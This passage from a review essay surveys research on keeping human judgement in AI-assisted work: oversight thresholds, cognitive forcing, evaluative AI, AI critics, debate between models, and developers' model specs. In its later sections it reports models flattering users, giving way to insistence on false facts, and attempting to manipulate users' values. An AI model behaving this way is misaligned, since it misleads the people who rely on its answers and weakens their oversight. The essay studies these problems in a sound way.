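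### A minimum for overseers

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, try to say how much understanding is enough. They define a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the least a person must understand about a task to oversee an AI system that does it. The level depends on the field and on the person's role. Someone above it can do three things, and being good at one doesn't make up for failing another:

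- **Verify:** find errors and contradictions in an output that reads well.
- **Reconstruct:** work out the reasoning again, under time pressure, when the system fails or misleads.
- **Recognise limits:** notice when evidence is missing or the case is outside what the system can handle, and pass it to someone else.

They argue that below the threshold, the person can still click "approve" but no longer oversees anything. They distinguish this from deskilling, because an overseer doesn't need all the skills of the person who once did the work. A programmer may forget the exact syntax of a language but must still understand what the program assumes and how it could fail.

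For each role, they want an organisation to write down what people must keep understanding, how to test it without AI, and what failure would look like. For doctors, the tests include finding errors planted in a patient's chart and listing the possible diagnoses unaided. The second test is hard to reconcile with their statement that doctors needn't be able to diagnose without AI.

Requiring overseers to reconstruct the system's reasoning is also too strict when a proof checker or a laboratory test can show whether the answer is correct. Overseers may be unable to reconstruct it when, as Bainbridge noted, the system makes better decisions than they do.

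Lin and colleagues offer no data, and their boldest claim, that oversight collapses suddenly at some point, is untested. The experiments on learning compare average scores, which can't reveal a sudden collapse. To find one, researchers would have to compare people with different levels of understanding and see whether the share of AI errors they catch drops sharply at some level. The proposal could still hold without a sudden drop, just as a driving test needs a pass mark even though driving ability presumably varies gradually.

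A hospital could measure parts of the threshold with planted errors, like those Anthropic used on its testers, but it would need a fair number of them for each physician. With ten planted errors and a pass mark of eight, a physician who catches only 60% of errors in the long run would still pass about one time in six, and one who catches 90% would fail about one time in 14. With 40 planted errors and a pass mark of 32, both risks fall below 2%. People may also be more alert during a test than during routine work, so the hospital would learn more by planting errors there without announcing when.

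Choosing the pass mark is harder, because it depends on how many missed melanomas are acceptable and how much checking costs. Lin and colleagues leave the choice to the institutions that use AI, and say that their threshold isn't a proposal for regulation. But a hospital that wants short appointments has a reason to set the pass mark low, and the company selling the system has a reason to call any level sufficient. In medicine, the bodies that license doctors would be better placed to choose, because they already set examinations and don't profit from the number of patients a clinic sees. No such body licenses office workers who supervise AI agents, so their employers would probably decide.

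Their most useful proposal is that when someone can't reach the threshold, the organisation must change the system, give that person a smaller role, or assign the responsibility to someone who can carry it.

### Who loses most

Kai Yao argues that a society hasn't solved the problem if a few experts keep their understanding while everyone else loses it. He asks that people affected by a system be able to reach someone who can explain a decision and has the power to change it, without every patient having to learn dermatology. That takes patients who know they can object, doctors with enough independent judgement to take an objection seriously, and institutions that act on it.

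Unequal loss of these capacities is therefore a matter of justice. Suppose one clinic gives its doctors time to practise without the system, while another, in a poorer district, relies on it to see twice as many patients. Doctors at the first clinic are more likely to notice when the system is wrong. Patients at the second may have a right to refuse the AI, but Yao says that right isn't meaningful if using it means a long delay or worse care. He adds that institutions already tend to discount the testimony of some groups, so the people with the most reason to contest a decision may be the least likely to succeed.

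The same inequality could arise among learners. Liu and colleagues think students with fewer academic resources may be the most vulnerable, though their experiments didn't test this. A student whose only help is a chatbot may have no one to notice, as a good teacher could, when she has stopped thinking for herself.

The strongest counterargument is that AI also gives people help they never had. Yao grants that it can provide patient tutoring, translation and support for disabled users. The poorer clinic may have had no dermatologist before, and its patients may get more accurate diagnoses with the system than they did without it. Withholding the system to protect doctors' skills would then harm the people the argument is meant to protect. It would be fairer to let the clinic use the system and to fund time for its doctors to practise and a specialist they can call, both of which the richer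 clinic already has.

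## Designs, training and model behaviour that support human judgement

A clinic that wants its doctors to use an AI system without simply deferring to it can change the timing and form of the system's suggestions. It can also train the doctors, or choose a model that openly indicates when it is uncertain. Most of the experiments study timing and form.

### Thinking before the answer appears

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people think before they see or accept an AI answer. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make clinicians pause before they settle on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice and tested three versions:

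- People chose an answer, then saw the AI's and could change theirs.
- People waited 30 seconds for the AI's answer while a message said it was processing the image.
- People saw the AI's answer only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and swap it for something with a similar flavour and fewer carbohydrates. The researchers simulated the AI and made it pick the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. The table shows how well people found the right one.

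| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, although people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Over all questions, forcing made almost no difference. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. Resisting correct advice mostly cancelled the gain from resisting wrong advice. The experiment found no significant differences between the three versions.

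People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants disliked them, but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system were not statistically significant overall. They were significant only among people with a high need for cognition, meaning people who enjoy effortful thinking.

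People with a high need for cognition seemed to benefit most, and Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient by nearly the same amount in both groups, 21 points among people with a high need for cognition and 17 points among the rest. But only the first group also got significantly better at choosing the best replacement.

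### Forcing with language models

Later experiments with language models found the same trade-off. Bo and colleagues (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o on two hard logic questions from a law school entrance test, and on how many beans were in two jars. Everyone answered first, then saw advice that was often wrong. One group saw it in its ordinary form, and each of the others saw one of three changes:

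- a disclaimer asking them to verify the information
- red and pink highlighting on words the model had been less certain of when it generated them
- an argument that led to the answer without stating it

The table gives the results for the logic questions where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The last column is d′, calculated from the published rates.

| Form of advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
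|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

All three changes reduced over-reliance. With highlighting and implicit answers, people also followed less of the correct advice, though that drop could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the paper's measure of appropriate reliance, the ratio of correct to wrong advice followed, and none of the changes improved that ratio for the jars.

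The standard one-sentence disclaimer may not have worked better than the designs that demand real effort, and it would be surprising if it had. The researchers made twelve comparisons on that ratio, so one result at p = 0.04 could easily be chance. They also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every time. None of the changes significantly improved final accuracy on the logic questions. Accuracy averaged 46%, slightly below the 50% that people would have scored by copying the AI.

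Forcing can also fail to reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

Whether working alone first helps also depends on how much time people have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people read conflicting documents about chemical contamination in a town and write an essay defending a decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, with a GPT-4o chatbot available for all, part or none of that time. Essay scores mainly reflect the number of valid arguments.

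| Chatbot available | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes scored higher if they began alone. The overall reversal is very unlikely to be due to chance, but no two of the 30-minute groups differed significantly from each other.

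People who got the chatbot for the last 10 of their 30 minutes had the best results overall. They made about as many arguments as people who never had it, and their essays were significantly less one-sided. They had already read the documents and formed a view, so the chatbot could add what they had missed. People who had the chatbot throughout remembered significantly less of the documents than people who never had it.

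### Questions instead of answers

An AI can also make people think by asking them questions. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested this on 204 people who judged whether socially divisive statements were logically sound. For example, a statement might claim that crime fell after a new mayor took office, so her policies must have reduced it. An AI giving an ordinary explanation would say that the conclusion doesn't follow, while one that asks questions would say something like "If crime fell after she took office, does it follow that her policies caused the fall?"

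People who got questions were better at spotting flawed statements than people who got no help or who got explanations from an AI that was always correct. According to the MIT Media Lab's project page, the questions also made people keener to check other sources. A question like this still conveys the AI's assessment, because it points to the step the AI rated as weak. It would be useful to know what happens when the AI is wrong and its question makes people doubt a sound argument.

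The choice of question also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, including one based on a long set of product reviews. An AI produced a plan and a draft for each task, and three of the five contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions. A second group answered "what if" questions about how the result would change if a key step were different. A third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered none.

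People who answered questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was significant. But the assumptions group did not do significantly better than people who answered no questions, so the study gives only weak evidence that asking questions helps. People also misjudged what helped them, rating the two kinds of question together as significantly more helpful than the assumptions questions alone.

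A regression in the same paper gives the opposite result, with lower odds of an accurate judgement for the assumptions group than for the group with no questions. It also implies that people did better on the tasks with planted errors, although they did worse in the raw figures. If the researchers accidentally coded the outcome backwards, that would explain both reversals.

### Evidence without a recommendation

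Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that AI systems should often give no recommendation. He imagines two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives evidence for and against that option and any alternative you raise. Most AI systems behave like Bluster, but when Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

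He calls the alternative "evaluative AI". The physician would enter melanoma as her hypothesis, and the system would list the evidence for and against it. She could then do the same for a harmless growth. Miller thinks this fits how experts already work, since they tend to narrow the options by intuition and then test each one. He intends it for important decisions that people make rarely and are accountable for. A dermatologist who sees 40 patches a day might not have time for it.

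Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that gives each piece of evidence a weight:

weight of evidence = log [ P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false) ]

Evidence with a positive weight supports the hypothesis, and evidence with a negative weight counts against it. If the pieces of evidence are independent, their weights can be added. In an example with invented figures, one in 20 patches like this patient's is a melanoma, so the odds are 1 to 19. A waxy surface appears on 10% of melanomas and 80% of other patches, so it divides the odds by 8 (a weight of −2.1, using natural logarithms). A recent change of colour appears in 60% of melanomas and 5% of other patches, so it multiplies the odds by 12 (a weight of +2.5).

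The probability of melanoma is about 0.7% with the waxy surface alone and about 7% with the change of colour as well. A system that gave only the likelier diagnosis would output "harmless" in both cases. But if a missed melanoma is 50 times as bad as a needless biopsy, a biopsy is worthwhile when the probability is above about 2%, so the change of colour reverses her decision, and she can see this from the weights.

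Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed with the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction and the evidence for it | 82% | 74% |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 59% | 54% |
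| Evidence for and against all three prices, with the prediction hidden | 76% | 53% |

Giving people evidence on all three prices greatly reduced their agreement with wrong predictions and modestly reduced their agreement with correct ones. People also gave better estimates overall and took no longer. But if these rates held for a model that was right 90% of the time, people would lose about six correct answers in every 100 and avoid only two wrong ones. At those rates, the design can increase the number of correct answers only if the model is right less than about 76% of the time. A hospital might still want the design for a more accurate system if the wrong answers it prevents are the dangerous ones.

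Evidence can also mislead people when it comes without a recommendation. In a follow-up study, all the evidence for one house favoured a medium price and everyone chose medium, but the actual price was high.

A second test was less favourable. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. Those who could click buttons to see evidence for and against had the highest average error of the five groups, including the group with no AI, though the differences could be due to chance. Only 63% of those who had the buttons opened both sets of evidence every time.

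How the two experiments presented evidence matters for anyone designing such a system. Kornowicz hid the evidence until people asked for it, and many didn't ask, although they could earn up to £6 for accurate answers. Palod and colleagues simply showed people arguments for and against an answer, and people became somewhat better at judging it. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the task and the number of questions.

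### A second AI as critic

An organisation can help people find flaws instead of making them look harder. In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws.

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, did the same for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They paid people to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one, which gave them known errors to train on. The trained critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

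By 2026, AI critics were an ordinary product feature. Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* (2026) recommends one built into Claude Code, a new agent that reviews work it had no part in. Anthropic says such an agent is more likely to catch errors but gives no figures. The company had interviewed 129 people who had signed up for its courses, most of them experienced users. Ten accounts described using a second AI to check the first.

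A drawback of using an AI critic to check another AI's answer is that the person now depends on two AI systems instead of one. How serious this is depends on whether she can check the criticism herself. If the critic's only output is "this answer is wrong", she has two opinions and no way to choose between them. A specific criticism, such as "the dose in line four is ten times the maximum in the guideline", is something she can look up without having to trust the critic.

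A critic can also show her where to look. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the critic flags 40 of those and 95 correct ones. She would have to check 135 answers instead of 1,000. About 30% of them would be wrong instead of 5%, which could make it easier for her to stay alert, because people tend to miss errors that are rare.

The objection applies fully to the other ten errors, because she now has a reason not to look for them. They may also be the hardest to catch, since AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. So she should still check a few unflagged answers at random, which would also show the clinic how much the critic misses.

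### Debate before a human judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a more elaborate procedure in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, taking turns to attack each other's claims, and a person who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so honest arguments would usually win.

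In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested whether a debate between two language models helps people answer questions about a story they haven't read. The models had read the story and argued for different answers, and the system marked which of their quotations came from the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

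Those judges had a great advantage, because they knew which quotations were real. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues had weaker language models judge debates between stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Debate improved on the judge answering alone mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

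A more recent experiment used a subject on which people already have strong views, rather than stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19 after either a debate or a conversation with one AI adviser. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% overall. People who already held mainstream beliefs gained more than sceptics, who were wrong more often.

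For the physician, one system would argue for melanoma and the other for a harmless growth, both quoting the patient's notes. If the change of colour was in the notes, the first system would have every reason to bring it up. If nobody had recorded it, neither system could mention it, and she could hear a thorough debate that left out the most important fact.

### Training people to catch errors

There is little evidence that sending staff on a course, as many organisations do, reduces over-reliance on AI. In one trial, errors planted in ChatGPT's suggestions misled physicians who had all completed a course in AI literacy. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, but the course clearly wasn't enough. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on clinical diagnosis in which interventions at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching clinicians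 about bias in advance.

Teaching people about the particular system they will use may work better than general lessons about AI. Chiang and Yin, in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions* (2022), gave people different tutorials before they worked with a prediction model. An interactive tutorial about that model reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task themselves, but the tutorials made no difference to people who were bad at it.

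Anthropic's interviewees likewise most often named lack of expertise in the subject as the main obstacle to checking Claude's work. The company had expected them to name lack of time. One interviewee had watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's gardening advice. A general course in AI can teach people that they ought to check an AI's work, but not the subject knowledge they need to do it, such as how to recognise a melanoma.

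The interviews also suggest that people learn from mistakes they discover. In 18 accounts, someone had missed an error by Claude, and half of those people said it had changed how they worked. Some now made Claude quote its source before giving a recommendation, or approved each step of a long task instead of only the end result. These are self-reports from keen users, and dramatic failures are easier to remember.

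An organisation can produce such lessons safely by planting errors and telling people straight away whether they caught them. Airports already do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and the screener learns immediately whether she has missed one.

Experiments support the method. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues had people search images of luggage for weapons and tools. People missed far more of these targets when they were rare, mostly because people became more willing to say that nothing was there. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short practice sessions with frequent targets and feedback on every search worked. The benefit carried over to later searches in which targets were rare and people got no feedback.

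A clinic could try similar practice by starting the week with 20 cases in which the system is wrong half the time, but this would need testing with AI advice. Wolfe's practice sessions changed how ready people were to report a target without changing how well they could recognise one. A similar change in doctors might lead them to reject more of the system's correct suggestions along with more of its wrong ones.

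To get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, doctors have to learn more about skin lesions. They can do this by practising without AI, and the system's own explanations may also help. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compare the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would probably have given. These improved people's own skill more than ordinary explanations did, without reducing accuracy during the task. A doctor might read, "You may be thinking of a harmless growth because the surface is waxy, but the colour has changed recently," which teaches her something she can use with the next patient.

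### What developers ask of their models

Screens and training depend on hospitals and other employers. Companies that build language models can also shape how their models treat users, and two of these companies publish detailed rules for this.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, describing the values and behaviour it wants the model to have. Anthropic wants Claude to be calibrated, which means expressing as much confidence as the evidence supports, and to volunteer information the user would want. Claude is also meant to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and to tell people things they may not want to hear. It is meant to encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions.

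Under the constitution, dependence can be acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude needn't give a lesson. That may not be true of someone who has said she wants to improve her own skills. By that standard, a trainee dermatologist and an experienced one could deserve different answers to the same question, but Claude would have to know which of them was asking.

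OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to flatter users or change their position merely to agree with them. A model may raise concerns about what a user wants to do, but should generally leave the decision to the user. The Model Spec also ranks the possible outcomes when a model answers a question, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
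5. a confident wrong answer

This order makes sense for the physician. A confident "harmless" that turns out to be melanoma is the worst result, and silence would at least have left her with her own suspicion. But a ranking doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than the next, so it can't determine how confident the model should be before it gives a definite answer.

Expressions of uncertainty affect how much people rely on a model's answers, depending on the wording. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) in which people relied less on wrong answers that included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...". The impersonal "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been chance. Such phrases help people only if the model uses them more often when it is wrong, because people will learn to ignore them if it hedges everything.

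### Do the models comply?

A model may not follow a published rule. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tested language models on six kinds of behaviour that support users' control over their lives, including asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation, encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. Support was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models scored best across the six, but worst at avoiding attempts to manipulate users' values. Language models generated the test questions and graded the answers, so the scores partly reflect those models' criteria for supportive behaviour.

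In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues looked for weak points in the rules that AI companies write for their models. They generated a very large set of requests that forced models to choose between two legitimate values, such as being helpful and being frank. OpenAI's models broke the company's own Model Spec far more often on requests where different models gave very different answers. The AI models used as judges also disagreed about what counted as a violation, which suggests that some rules are too vague to settle hard cases.

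The models fail most clearly when a user disagrees with them. Both companies ask their models not to give way to mere insistence, but models from both often gave way when Tang and colleagues' simulated user kept arguing for a false fact. A physician can't assume that a model will keep to a correct answer just because its developer has told it to.

### The wish for a quick answer

Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid friction. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the update had made the model too agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. People had tended to approve of answers that flattered them. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, when the AI was wrong, people did worst with the designs they trusted and preferred most. A company that improves its product by asking users what they like may therefore remove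 the features that help them.

The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that professionals in medicine or law may accept designs that slow them down, but that consumers usually abandon systems that demand effort, however beneficial. This is his judgement, and he gave no figures. If he is right, a chatbot company that makes all users give their own answer before seeing the chatbot's will lose users to a company that doesn't.

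An optional feature avoids that problem, but the people who turn it on may be the ones who need it least. Anthropic offers an add-on that makes Claude suggest further checks after a complex task, but says only that "directional evidence" from a few businesses suggests it helps. A more promising approach is to add friction only where the benefit justifies it. The Harvard group behind the meal experiment has built a system that uses test questions to estimate how heavily a person relies on the AI, and intervenes more with those who rely on it most.

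A dermatology clinic could choose how its AI system responds based on how much harm a mistake could cause. The system might give an immediate answer about a wart, but ask for the physician's own diagnosis before commenting on any dark patch that has changed. The physician would then have to stop and think about a few patients a day instead of all of them.

Working without the AI first still takes time. When people in Zhi and colleagues' experiment had only 10 minutes, those who got the chatbot only at the end wrote the weakest essays. A clinic that introduces an answer-first design but keeps its one-minute appointments could make its doctors' decisions worse. The clinic can lengthen its appointments, but nobody can do the same for someone at home who asks a chatbot about a patch on his back and wants an answer before bed.
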